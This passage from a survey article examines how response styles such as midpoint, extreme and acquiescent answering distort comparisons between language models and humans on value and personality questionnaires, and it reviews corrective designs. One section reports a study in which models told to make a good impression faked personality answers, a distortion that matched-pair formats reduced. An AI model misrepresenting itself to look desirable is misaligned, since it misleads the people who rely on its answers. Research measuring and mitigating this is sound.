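| Always 5 | 1.85 | 0.63 |
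| Random, all options equally likely | 1.49 | 0.70 |
| Random, in the human proportions | 1.34 | 0.73 |

More people agree (40%) than disagree (30%), but the neutral answer scores best. It even scores better than a model that reproduces the human distribution perfectly, because that model's answer often differs from that of the person it is compared with.

The best constant answer on a single item is the human median. Raising the model's answer by one point moves it closer to everyone who answered higher and further from everyone else, so this raises the score only if more than half of people answered higher. In the example, 70% of people answered above 2, so moving from 2 to 3 raises the score. Only 40% answered above 3, so moving from 3 to 4 lowers it. The median can differ from the midpoint. If 60% of people strongly agreed, a model that always answered 5 would score best.

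### Ten models and the European Social Survey

Wightman and colleagues used this score in an August 2026 study that compared ten commercial models with 50,116 people from 30 countries who took part in the 2023–24 round of the European Social Survey. The 53 questions covered subjects such as trust, climate change and gender equality, and included the 21-item PVQ. Each model answered every question 20 times in default mode, and the researchers used its most common answer to each. They left out eight questions that at least one model never answered.

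| Model | Alignment score | Questions answered identically in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.745 | 73% |
| Mistral Large | 0.708 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.703 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.699 | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.611 | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.608 | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.591 | 49% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning | 0.584 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.581 | 54% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning | 0.581 | 32% |

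Under this formula, a model that always chose the exact centre would score at least 0.60 on a five-point scale, 0.58 on a six-point scale and 0.55 on an eleven-point scale, even if every person chose an end. If people spread their answers evenly over the options, it would score about 0.75 on all three. The best model in the study therefore scored about the same as a midpoint responder would against evenly spread answers, and the weakest scored about the minimum a midpoint responder could get.

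The study links all three top-ranked models to midpoint responding, which suggests that this habit raised their scores. However, it is inconsistent about which models tend to answer at the midpoint. The main text names Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, while the appendix names Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large, the two that, as described earlier, matched moderate people much better than extreme ones.

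These scores do not prove that midpoint answering lowers a model's match with human norms. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the study does not describe as midpoint-prone, scored almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6. The models in the lower group may have lost points for a different reason. On this survey's PVQ form, a model that answered 6 ("not like me at all") to a portrait most people rate 2 would score only 0.33 on that item, and portraits make up nearly half of the questions. A model might answer this way because it treats the portraits as inapplicable to an AI, or because it reads the scale backwards. Scoring the portraits separately from the other questions would test this explanation.

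#### Do response styles explain the group differences?

The study focused on which people the models resemble rather than which model scores highest. Alignment was higher for people with more education and income, and lower for religious people. The largest gap was between countries, with average alignment 0.09 higher for Sweden than for Bulgaria.

Wightman and colleagues considered whether these gaps could come from how people use the scale. They calculated each group's alignment with an imaginary model that always chose the exact centre. Such a model has no opinions, so they reasoned that any differences between groups must reflect response styles. The groups did differ, but not in a pattern that could explain the main findings. The researchers conclude that extreme responding does not account for these findings, although it may contribute to the results for some groups and for the midpoint-prone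 models.

Another of their results supports this reply. Country of residence explained 27.8% of the variation in people's alignment with Claude Opus 4.6, but only 7.3% for Mistral Large. If midpoint responding determined both models' alignment, the two figures should be similar. However, people with moderate opinions also match the imaginary model well, so it doesn't measure response style alone.

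The group differences are also more stable than the scores. When the researchers resampled both the people and the models' 20 answers, DeepSeek V4's score ranged from 0.59 to 0.65, but the pattern across groups hardly changed. They conclude that a model's absolute score means little. However, the gap between the four leading models and the rest was larger than this uncertainty.

### Models that answered almost at random

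A model can also seem to represent a group without favouring the midpoint. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey and recorded the probability of each answer letter. The questions covered facts about the respondent, such as sex, health insurance and employment.

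All the models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, were biased towards or against the letter A. To remove this effect, the researchers asked each question with the options in many orders and averaged the results. The base models then gave every answer almost the same probability, whatever the question. A model that always chose A would produce the same result, since each answer is labelled A equally often.

Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from one question to the next, but on average they were still closer to equal probabilities than to the answers of the US population or any single state. GPT-4 came closest to people, but its answers were closer to the census than to equal probabilities on only 6 of the 25 questions.

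A model that answers at random appears to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. Suppose one group splits 50–50 on a yes–no question and another splits 90–10. The model matches the first group perfectly and misses the second by 40 percentage points, although its answers have nothing to do with either group's views. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same relationship in opinion surveys covering 60 US demographic groups and 60 countries.

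Their result offers a simple explanation for an influential earlier finding. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models best matched Americans who had lower incomes, were politically moderate, or were Protestant or Catholic, and that models poorly reflected people over 65 and the widowed. The well-matched groups had the most evenly spread answers of the income, political and religious groups in those surveys, while people over 65 and the widowed had the least evenly spread answers of the age and marital groups. Three of the most heavily trained models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models, did not fit the pattern before the researchers randomised the option order.

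#### Newer models have the opposite problem

These results are now out of date, because many newer models concentrate on one answer instead of spreading their probability evenly. In the European Social Survey study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in all 20 runs on about three-quarters of the questions, though DeepSeek V4 rarely did. *Beyond Averages*, which simulated shoppers, describes the models it tested as predicting one typical answer for each situation. Several reproduced which combinations of brand and promotion people preferred, with correlations above 0.85. But for the quantity people bought, no model matched the spread of human answers as well as a simple baseline.

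Concentrated answers also distort comparisons between groups, because the result depends on how much the people in each group disagree with each other. Suppose two groups both have a median of 3 on a five-point item, but everyone in one group answers 3 while the other group's answers are spread evenly over the scale. A model that always answers 3 has an alignment of 1.00 with the united group and 0.76 with the divided one. If researchers compared whole distributions, a model that answers at random would appear closer to the divided group, so disagreement within the groups would affect that result too.

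### Matching the average but not the pattern

Whether a model seems human-like can depend on the measure used. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), models answered a survey of security experts. Their answers looked close to the experts' on one common measure of similarity between distributions, but most models did much worse on a second measure that penalised differences more heavily. Random variation between runs could not explain the mismatch with the experts.

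Both measures, like the alignment score, treat each question separately, but people's answers to different questions are related. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) therefore measures whether models reproduce these relationships.

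The self-correlation distance summarises how much a model's correlations between questions differ from those of people. The method calculates a correlation for every pair of questions, across respondents for people and across repeated runs for a model. In each run, the model answers the whole questionnaire in one conversation. The distance is zero if the two sets of correlations are identical.

Libovický applied this to four small models and 143 questions from the World Values Survey, and also measured the squared difference between the model's answers and the human average on a 0–1 scale. Some of the results for the United States, with comparisons between countries for reference, were:

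| Comparison | Squared difference in answers | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Between human populations | 0.009–0.069 | 0.64–0.95 |
| Mistral 7B and US respondents | 0.022 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3 8B and US respondents | 0.059 | 1.29 |

In both model rows, the models reasoned before answering and chose their words partly at random. Mistral's average answers were as close to Americans' as another Western country's might be, but the relationships between its answers differed from the American pattern far more than those of any two human populations differed. Llama 3 matched the relationships better than Mistral did, but the averages less well. Across all models and settings, the self-correlation distance ranged from about 1.1 to 2.1. Mistral's answers were also more strongly correlated with each other than people's were, so its runs followed simpler and more rigid patterns.

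This measure is useful because a model can't do well on it merely by answering near the human average. A constant shift or stretch in a model's ratings wouldn't affect it, but a response style that varies from run to run would, because rating everything high in some runs and low in others would make unrelated questions correlate. Earlier answers in the same conversation can also influence later ones, so some of the rigidity may come from the model staying consistent with them. Newer, larger models may do better than these four.

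### Human norms contain response styles too

Response styles differ between countries, so the human answers in these comparisons are not a neutral standard. Liu, Harbaugh and colleagues (2017) give an example from an international study of school mathematics in *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles*. On four questions about students' confidence in mathematics, 20% of US students chose only the ends of the scale, while more than 10% of Hong Kong students chose only the two middle options.

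Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, also varies between groups. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of European surveys, cites evidence that it is higher in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. Within the United States, it tends to be higher among people who are over 65, poorer or less educated, according to *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities*.

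These differences matter for the European Social Survey study, which also found lower alignment among less educated people. Wightman and colleagues checked whether extreme answers explained the group differences they found, but their midpoint baseline does not isolate acquiescence. If less educated Europeans also agree more readily with any statement, their answers could differ from a model's even when their opinions are the same. Testing this would require reverse-keyed items, which the PVQ lacks.

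Response styles can be strong enough to change a study's conclusion about people. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, reanalysed a study of love in 45 countries. The original study had found that people in more developed countries reported more intense love, but only up to a certain level of development. When they allowed for differences in extreme responding, the estimated curvature shrank from −0.06 to −0.04, and its uncertainty interval included zero. The original result may have come partly from how people used the scale, though the weaker estimate does not rule out a real curve.

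The same problem arises when researchers ask which country a model most resembles. A model that avoids the ends of the scale may appear closest to a country where people do the same, even if their values differ.

### What it takes to put a model on a human scale

Before comparing two groups' scores, psychologists test for measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire works in the same way for both. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that models should have to pass this test before researchers interpret their scores as human traits. The usual model of an answer to one item is

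**answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise**

The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept is the average answer when the trait level is zero. Two respondents with the same trait level should have the same expected answer, whichever group they belong to. Researchers distinguish four levels of invariance, each adding a condition to the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
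|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which trait | Only the general structure |
| Metric | Loadings | How traits relate to each other |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average trait levels |
| Strict | Amount of noise | How widely answers vary |

A claim that a model is more conscientious than the average person requires scalar invariance, meaning that the questionnaire items have the same loadings and intercepts for the model and for humans. Response styles undermine this invariance because a directional bias changes the intercepts, and compression changes both the intercepts and the loadings.

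Liu and colleagues simulated two groups of 3,000 respondents for whom the questionnaire worked identically, then made some respondents in one group choose only the ends of the scale and some in the other choose only the middle options. A standard test rejected scalar invariance in 67% of 1,000 simulated data sets when 20% of each group was affected, and in 99% when 30% was affected.

With 20% affected, the response styles also inflated the estimated gap between the groups' averages from 0.9 to about 1.4 and more than doubled the estimated variance of the group that used the ends of the scale. Two popular measures of how well a statistical model fits the data were still almost perfect, so a researcher who relied on them would have missed the problem.

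An invariance test could miss a directional bias if the questionnaire has only forward-keyed items, as the PVQ does, and those items have similar loadings.

#### Do models meet the standard?

The available evidence suggests that questionnaire items don't relate to each other in models as they do in people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 test by Florian Dorner and colleagues, who gave three models a standard personality inventory. The models' answers did not group into the five traits as people's do, and the five-trait model fitted them poorly even where the items in a scale seemed consistent with each other. These models are old, but a much larger study by Meyer and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It found that forward and reverse items were related in opposite ways in models and people.

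Some researchers consider the standard too strict. Didenko and colleagues point out that human surveys often fail it as well. One analysis of an index of emancipative values, which concern freedom of choice and equality, found that only its questions on reproductive and sexual choice were comparable across countries. Christian Welzel, the political scientist who created the index, rejects strict invariance as a requirement. For the short PVQ in the European Social Survey, Wightman and colleagues cite evidence of metric invariance between countries. That would justify comparing how values relate to each other between countries, but not comparing their average levels.

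This is a good reason to be cautious about ranking countries, but it does little to justify comparing models with people. The human index may still be useful if its scores predict other things about a country, such as its institutions. To justify using a model's score, researchers would need similar evidence that it predicts the model's behaviour, and the PVQ results in the previous section provide little.

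It is also unclear how to run the test for one model, because estimating loadings and intercepts requires many respondents who differ in the trait. A researcher can use many models as respondents, but Sühr and colleagues note that thousands of published models derive from a few base models, so it is hard to say what a representative sample would be. Repeated runs or personas also produce variation, but for different reasons than people vary.

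### Why a percentile or z-score misleads for a single model

Researchers often express a model's score relative to people's scores, as a z-score or a percentile. A z-score is the model's score minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation among people. A percentile is the share of people who score lower than the model. Suppose human scores on a five-point questionnaire with only forward-keyed items follow a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7.

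| Model's trait level | Response style | Score | z-score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | None | 4.50 | 1.43 | 92 |
| 4.5 | Ratings half as far from the midpoint | 3.75 | 0.36 | 64 |
| 3.5 | None | 3.50 | 0.00 | 50 |
| 3.5 | Half a point added to every rating | 4.00 | 0.71 | 76 |

The model with the average trait level scores at the 76th percentile, above a model that has a much higher trait level but compresses its ratings. People's average scores differ by less than a point, so even a modest response style can move a model's score past those of a large part of the population.

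A model that gives every item the same answer may still have average scores like an ordinary person's. On a five-point inventory with balanced keying, where half the items for each trait are reverse-scored, such a model scores exactly 3 on every trait. Sühr and colleagues note that people's averages for the five traits on one such inventory ranged from 2.89 to 3.66.

The choice of norm group also affects the comparison. In the mathematics study, 45% of US students and 22% of Hong Kong students strongly agreed that they usually did well in maths. A model that gave this answer would therefore look more unusual compared with the Hong Kong students than with the US students. The two groups may differ in confidence as well as in response style, so neither comparison is obviously the right one.

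Giving a model a percentile among individuals also treats it as one person, but Sühr and colleagues note that researchers sometimes treat models as populations. If a model's score is an average over many personas, it resembles a country's average more than an individual's score. Country averages differ much less than individual scores do, so even an unusual country, or an unusual model scored this way, may lie near the 50th percentile of individuals.

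Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) use human data more cautiously in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. They present human scores as a benchmark for describing the models' answers and do not claim that the scores mean the same thing for models and people. They gave nine models a 50-item personality questionnaire in English and Chinese, as well as six other instruments. The models generally scored higher than people on agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect, and their scores were more tightly clustered.

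Their study also shows that a model and its norm group may not have answered the same questions. After up to five attempts per item, the models gave no valid answer to 27% of the items on emotional stability, 25% of those on extraversion and 22% of those on conscientiousness. The researchers calculated each score from the remaining items. If a model skips statements about worry or sadness and answers the milder ones, its emotional stability score comes from a different and possibly easier test than the one people took.

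## Which designs and corrections separate style from values?

Most remedies remove one response style but not others, so a study usually needs several. Centring and standardising adjust the finished scores, and prompts that ask models to use the full scale have only partly worked. The remedies below change the questions, the answer options or how answers are scored.

| Remedy | What it removes or reveals | Main assumption | Main cost | Tested on models? |
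|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced keying | Directional bias | The model understands reversed items | New items | Yes, for personality and risk |
| Both scale directions, averaged | Preferences for numbers and positions | The preference is equally strong in both directions | At least twice as many answers | Yes, including moral items |
| Scale reversed on half the items | The same preferences | The model reads the labels of each item | Almost none | No |
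| Versions with and without a midpoint | Shows how far results depend on the midpoint | Forced answers still mean something | Twice as many answers | Yes |
| Separate neutral options | Ambiguity of middle answers | The model uses the options as intended | Missing scores | Partly |
| Graded response model | Uneven distances between scale points | All respondents use the same thresholds | Many respondents | Yes, with personas |
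| Response tree | Midpoint and extreme responding | Style is separable from strength of opinion | Many respondents | No |
| Matched forced choice | Socially desirable answering | The paired statements are equally desirable | Some information about traits | Yes, with personas |
| Similarity-based scoring | Habits in choosing a number | The reference statements fit the answers | Reference statements for each topic | Yes, mainly for purchase intentions |

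### Balanced keying

Balanced keying is the most direct remedy for directional bias, because the bias cancels out when researchers average the forward items with the recoded reversed items. It does not remove compression, and a model that answers reversed items as if they were forward items will score near the midpoint whatever its values.

The PVQ would need new reverse-keyed items. In *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025), Lim, Song and colleagues used language models to generate four times as many items as the 40-item PVQ contains, half of them reverse-keyed. For a value with no natural opposite, such as achievement, a reversed item expresses a low level of the value.

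To choose items, Lim and colleagues simulated 500 respondents, each with a short persona and an added detail that might weaken the link between the value and the answer. They kept the items that correlated most strongly with the PVQ. Judged by real people's answers, this selection was among the best 13% of all possible ones. They did not test whether the reversed items reduced directional bias. The PVQ is also a doubtful standard for this purpose because all its items are forward. If respondents differ in bias, those items will correlate better with other forward items than with reversed ones.

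### Flipping the scale

Researchers can flip a rating scale without writing new items. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate nine moral statements from 1 to 7. Five statements concern impartial beneficence (helping everyone equally, even at personal sacrifice), and four concern instrumental harm (harming some people for a greater good).

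Each model answered every statement ten times under each of six instructions, for a total of 540 answers. Two instructions labelled the options with words alone, one in each order. The other four added numbers and covered every combination of "strongly agree" listed first or last and numbered 1 or 7. Averaging over all six cancels a preference for late options or high numbers. Comparing the four numbered versions could also show which preference a model has, but the published results combine these versions.

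A model that ignores the content of the questions can still have a neutral-looking average. If it always wrote 7, its recoded answer would be 7 in half of the numbered versions and 1 in the other half, giving a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. Falcon 40B came close to this on impartial beneficence, with a mean of 4.27 and a standard deviation of 2.76. Marraffini and colleagues discarded five of the 30 results, including this one, because the answers varied too much, though they chose the cut-off by eye.

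Flipping does not remove acquiescence, a general tendency to agree, because agreement raises the score on all nine statements. But acquiescence cannot explain why most models scored above the human average on impartial beneficence and below it on instrumental harm, which is the main result, because it would raise both scores. It could explain part of the result for Yi-6B, which scored above the human average on both.

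#### Why flipping every item alike did not help

Meyer and colleagues also flipped the scale, but they compared a run in the standard direction with one in which every item was flipped. The internal consistency of models' answers therefore still depended almost entirely on the share of reversed items.

Suppose a model adds half a point to every number it writes. This raises its agreement with every item by half a point if 5 means "strongly agree", and lowers it by the same amount if 5 means "strongly disagree". In both runs the bias moves all items together, which makes them correlate. A bias towards agreement would stay the same when the scale is reversed. Averaging the two runs would cancel the preference for high numbers, but analysing each run separately does not.

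#### Reversing the scale on half the items

As an alternative, Meyer and colleagues propose reversing the scale on only half of the items, though they have not tested this. Suppose a model's value for security is 4.5 on the six-point PVQ scale, and the model adds 0.5 to every number it gives.

| Label direction | Answer without bias | Answer with bias | Score after recoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 = "very much like me" | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
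| 1 = "very much like me" | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The average of the two scores is the true value, 4.5, and half the difference between them is the bias, 0.5. The method is attractive for the PVQ because it leaves the wording of the portraits unchanged. But like flipping every item, it removes only a preference for numbers or positions, not a tendency to rate every portrait as similar to oneself.

The 57-item PVQ has three items per value, so they can't be split evenly between the two directions. With two items in one direction and one in the other, a third of the bias would remain. A second run with the directions swapped would remove it.

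When each item has its own chat, researchers can ask every item in both directions, as Lim and colleagues did. Reversing half the items is more useful when the whole questionnaire appears in one conversation, because a model could copy its earlier answer if an item were repeated. However, the model might also overlook the change of direction between items.

### Changing the neutral options

Running a questionnaire with and without a midpoint shows how much a conclusion depends on midpoint responding, though it does not remove that tendency. If the ranking of values is the same in both versions, the midpoint did not create that ranking.

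QSTN, software by Kreutner and colleagues, automates this check by adding or removing a middle option, reversing the options, and removing "don't know". In their tests, changing the middle option usually changed some answers. The most stable of nine models, Llama 3.3 70B, gave an identical distribution of answers on 60% of questions, and the least stable, Llama 3.2 1B, did so on 3%.

When the forced-choice version and the version with a neutral option disagree, the forced answers may not reflect the model's real preferences. In the experiment by Mahajan and colleagues, preferences that models expressed only when forced to choose were largely noise. The version with a neutral option is therefore a safer source for the main result, and the forced version can serve as a check.

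Separate options help show what a neutral answer means. *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020) cites research on whether people choose the middle to express a moderate position or use it as a "dumping ground" for unsure and non-applicable answers. A questionnaire for models could keep "neutral" on the scale and offer "depends" and "does not apply" as separate options. Mahajan and colleagues tested "equal preference" and "depends", but "does not apply" remains untested.

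Adding options such as "depends" and "does not apply" creates missing data, because these answers cannot be averaged with the ratings. Marraffini and colleagues coded refusals as 0, outside their seven-point scale, which kept refusals apart from neutral answers. If two models skip different items, researchers should compare them only on the items that both rated, and report how often each model gave no rating. They should also vary the position of the extra options, because a model may favour whichever option comes last.

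### The graded response model

Averaging ratings assumes that the step from 2 to 3 means as much as the step from 4 to 5. The graded response model drops this assumption. It belongs to item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the respondents' traits and the properties of the items together. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) gives the basic formula for the probability that an answer is *k* or higher:

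**P(answer ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (trait − threshold for k)))**

The discrimination, *a*, measures how strongly answers to the item depend on the trait. Each threshold is the trait level at which a respondent has a 50% chance of answering *k* or higher. A five-point item has four thresholds, and they need not be evenly spaced.

Subtracting neighbouring probabilities gives the probability of each answer. Suppose the discrimination is 2, the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the respondent's trait level is 1.

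| Answer | Probability of this answer or a higher one | Probability of exactly this answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

For example, the probability of a 4 is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46.

The graded response model does not remove response styles by itself. It describes each respondent with one number per trait and applies the same thresholds to all respondents. A language model that chooses the midpoint regardless of the question therefore gets a moderate trait estimate, just as it would get a moderate average.

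### Response trees

A response tree gives each respondent separate scores for style. It treats a rating as a series of decisions: whether to be neutral, which side to take, and whether to choose the extreme option on that side. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of the decisions that lead to it. *fIRTree* (2021) calculates the probability of "strongly disagree" on a five-point item this way.

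Suppose respondents A and B each agree with a statement in 75% of their non-neutral answers. A is neutral 20% of the time and chooses an extreme option in 30% of its other answers. B is neutral 50% of the time and chooses an extreme option in 10% of its other answers.

| Answer | Neutral? | Which side? | Extreme? | Probability for A | Probability for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Disagree | Yes | 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
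| 2 | No | Disagree | No | 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.11 |
| 3 | Yes | – | – | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 4 | No | Agree | No | 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.34 |
| 5 | No | Agree | Yes | 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.04 |

The average rating is 3.52 for A and 3.28 for B. An ordinary score would suggest that A agrees more, but the tree attributes the whole difference to style.

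This attribution can be wrong. *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (2019) notes that a simple tree of this kind is not ordinal with respect to the trait, because the choice between "agree" and "strongly agree" depends on a separate characteristic of the respondent. If a model chooses "strongly agree" because it holds a value strongly, the tree treats that choice as extreme responding. Some trees reduce the problem by letting the trait affect several stages.

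A tree also cannot separate acquiescence from values on a questionnaire whose items are all forward-keyed, such as the PVQ. A tree for the PVQ would have no neutral stage, and it would have to divide four degrees of likeness but only two of unlikeness. *A psychometric modeling approach to fuzzy rating data* (2021) shows two different trees for a six-point scale, so the researcher has to choose one and justify the choice.

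None of the studies discussed here fits a response tree to models' answers. Researchers who can read a model's answer probabilities can at least calculate the probabilities at each stage for each item. If the probabilities of 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, the chance of a neutral answer is 0.40. Of the remaining 0.60, two-thirds is agreement and a quarter is at the ends of the scale. These figures do not show how much of the neutrality comes from the item and how much from the model's habits.

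#### What can stand in for respondents?

Both kinds of statistical model need many respondents because they estimate many parameters. For 60 items on a seven-point scale, a graded response model estimates one discrimination parameter and six thresholds per item, which makes 420 parameters, not counting the traits themselves, while each respondent supplies only 60 answers.

One respondent's answers, however many, cannot show whether the trait is high or the thresholds are low, because adding 1 to the trait and to every threshold leaves all the probabilities unchanged. With many respondents, researchers can set the average trait to zero and measure each respondent relative to it.

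Several things can stand in for respondents when researchers study one model, but each changes what the results describe:

- **Personas** supply known differences in traits. The estimated thresholds then describe how the model imitates people, which may differ from how it answers as itself.
- **Other models** keep the study in default mode, but even 56 models are a small sample for a questionnaire with hundreds of thresholds.
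- **Texts to be rated** replace respondents when a model acts as a judge. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), the quality of each text takes the place of the trait, and versions of the prompt take the place of items. A questionnaire about the model itself has no equivalent of these texts.

Researchers could also borrow thresholds from human data. This would assume that the items work the same way for models and people, which the available evidence contradicts.

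### Choosing between equally desirable statements

In a forced-choice format, the model compares statements instead of rating each one. If a model adds the same amount to every rating, that amount cancels out in the comparison. Socially desirable answering also cancels out, but only if the statements are equally desirable.

In February 2026, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji tested such a format in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. They first had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rate the desirability of each of 98 personality statements 30 times on a nine-point scale. As a check, the models also rated 100 adjectives, and their ratings correlated 0.95 with human ratings.

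An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs of statements about different traits. The statements in a pair differed in desirability by 0.03 points on average and by 0.18 at most. For example, the program paired "Accept people as they are" (agreeableness) with "Enjoy hearing new ideas" (openness). The format is called graded because respondents also indicate how much better one statement fits, on a seven-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. The researchers randomised which statement appeared on the left.

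For comparison, the same 60 statements appeared individually as seven-point Likert items. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered both versions as 50 personas with assigned trait levels. They did this once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression.

#### Results of the comparison

The researchers measured faking as the average shift in a trait between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of that shift across personas. With Likert items, all nine models shifted towards the desirable end on all five traits, by amounts comparable to those of people told to fake. With matched pairs, the shifts were much smaller and often close to zero, though still noticeable in some models.

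A format could also prevent faking by making the answers uninformative. For example, a model that always answered "about the same" would show no shift. Okada and colleagues therefore correlated each persona's assigned traits with those estimated from its honest answers. These correlations were often higher with Likert items, but with matched pairs most models still averaged at least 0.50, which the researchers consider acceptable. The matched pairs lost some information, perhaps partly because they collected 30 answers and the Likert version collected 60.

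The study provides good evidence that matched pairs limit faking when a model is told to make a good impression, but weaker evidence about its default answers, given without that instruction. It also covers personality, not values. Models can still favor the midpoint or the extremes, because they compare the statements in each pair on a seven-point scale.

#### Why simple totals are not comparable

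The obvious way to score forced choices is to count how often a respondent picks each value's statements. These totals can rank values within one respondent, but they cannot show which of two respondents holds a value more strongly.

Suppose model A's true levels of benevolence, security and power are 6, 5 and 4, and model B's are 3, 2 and 1. If each model chooses once between each pair of values, both choose benevolence twice, security once and power never. They get the same scores, although A holds every value more strongly.

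Scores like these, which add up to the same sum for everyone, are called ipsative. They also create false relationships, because a higher total for one value requires a lower total for another. With five values whose totals vary equally, the correlations between them must average −0.25, even if the values are unrelated.

Okada and colleagues avoided simple totals by using a Thurstonian model. It gives each statement a utility, which is the respondent's trait level multiplied by the statement's discrimination, with a minus sign if the statement is reverse-keyed. The answer depends on the difference:

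**signal = (utility of right statement − utility of left statement) / √2**

The model then converts the signal into probabilities for the seven answers with thresholds, as in the graded response model.

Mixed keying helps this model recover absolute trait levels. When both statements in a pair are forward-keyed, the choice depends on the difference between two traits. In a mixed pair, where one statement is reversed, it depends on their sum. An example is "Cut others to pieces" (low agreeableness) against "Dislike myself" (high neuroticism). If the discriminations are equal, raising all of a respondent's traits by one point changes their answers only to mixed pairs. The researchers required 40% to 60% of the pairs to be mixed.

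Pairing the existing PVQ portraits would therefore mainly show the relative importance of values. To compare the overall strength of two models' values, a forced-choice PVQ would also need reversed portraits.

### Scoring free-text answers by similarity

Another approach lets the model answer in its own words, then converts the text into a rating. Benjamin Maier and colleagues developed one version for *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, the study in which models almost always rated their interest in a product as 3.

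The researchers wrote a reference statement for each of the five scale points. A separate model converted the answer and the reference statements into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The more similar the answer was to a reference statement, the more probability its scale point received. The researchers repeated this with six sets of reference statements and averaged the results.

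Similarity scoring brought the answers much closer to those of real consumers. On a measure where 1 means identical distributions, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 with direct ratings to 0.88, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 0.39 to 0.80. Asking the same model to convert its text into a number gave scores in between, 0.72 for GPT-4o and 0.59 for Gemini. Noise in the human data limits how strongly a model's answers can correlate with people's product preferences. GPT-4o reached 90% of that limit with similarity scoring, up from 80% with direct ratings.

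A realistic distribution does not guarantee that a model's ratings track people's product preferences. When the researchers removed the consumers' demographic details, Gemini's distribution became even more realistic (0.91), but its correlation with those preferences fell from 92% of the maximum to 50%.

#### The anchor problem returns

Similarity scoring removes the effect of a model's habits in choosing digits, but it makes the result depend on the reference statements. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, compared two styles of reference statement. For the lowest satisfaction rating, the formal statement began "I am very dissatisfied", and the naturalistic one began "Terrible. I was frustrated and angry the entire time".

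The first test used 17 human-written answers with known ratings. With the best settings for each style, the formal statements gave the correct rating for 9 answers (53%) and the naturalistic ones for 14 (82%). Formal statements share so many words that their embeddings are hard to tell apart. But the gap is only five answers, and the two styles used different settings.

On a larger set of 69 answers, accuracy was 65% to 67%, and 91% of ratings were within one point of the correct one. Accuracy varied by topic, from 90% for satisfaction to 33% for importance, although each topic had only eight to ten answers. The low accuracy for importance is a concern for value research because value questionnaires mainly ask what is important to someone.

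The results also depend on how similarities are converted into probabilities. In one example, an answer's similarities to the five reference statements ranged from 0.812 to 0.895. Using them directly as weights would give every scale point a probability of about 0.2. Vera Pichardo therefore rescaled the similarities to run from 0 to 1 and used a temperature to control how strongly the closest statement dominates.

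If the stretched similarities for the points 1 to 5 are 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the probability of a 5 is 0.68 at a temperature of 0.2 but 0.31 at a temperature of 1. The researcher can make the same text look more or less extreme by changing the temperature, so the share of endpoint answers from this method partly reflects how the text was mapped to the scale.

Letting a language model rate the text was more accurate. Claude gave the correct rating for 87% of the 69 answers and GPT-4o for 83%. Vera Pichardo still prefers embeddings because they keep the scoring separate from the model that writes the answers, and because the errors of model raters varied only about a quarter as much as those of embeddings. The paper treats this smaller spread as a distortion, but it can also mean that the ratings are better. Researchers should check any scorer they use against human ratings of answers about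 values, though no scorer can correct an answer that was evasive or socially desirable.

### What a study should report

Several of these remedies need new instruments or large samples, but any study can report enough for readers to judge how response styles affected its results. The minimum is:

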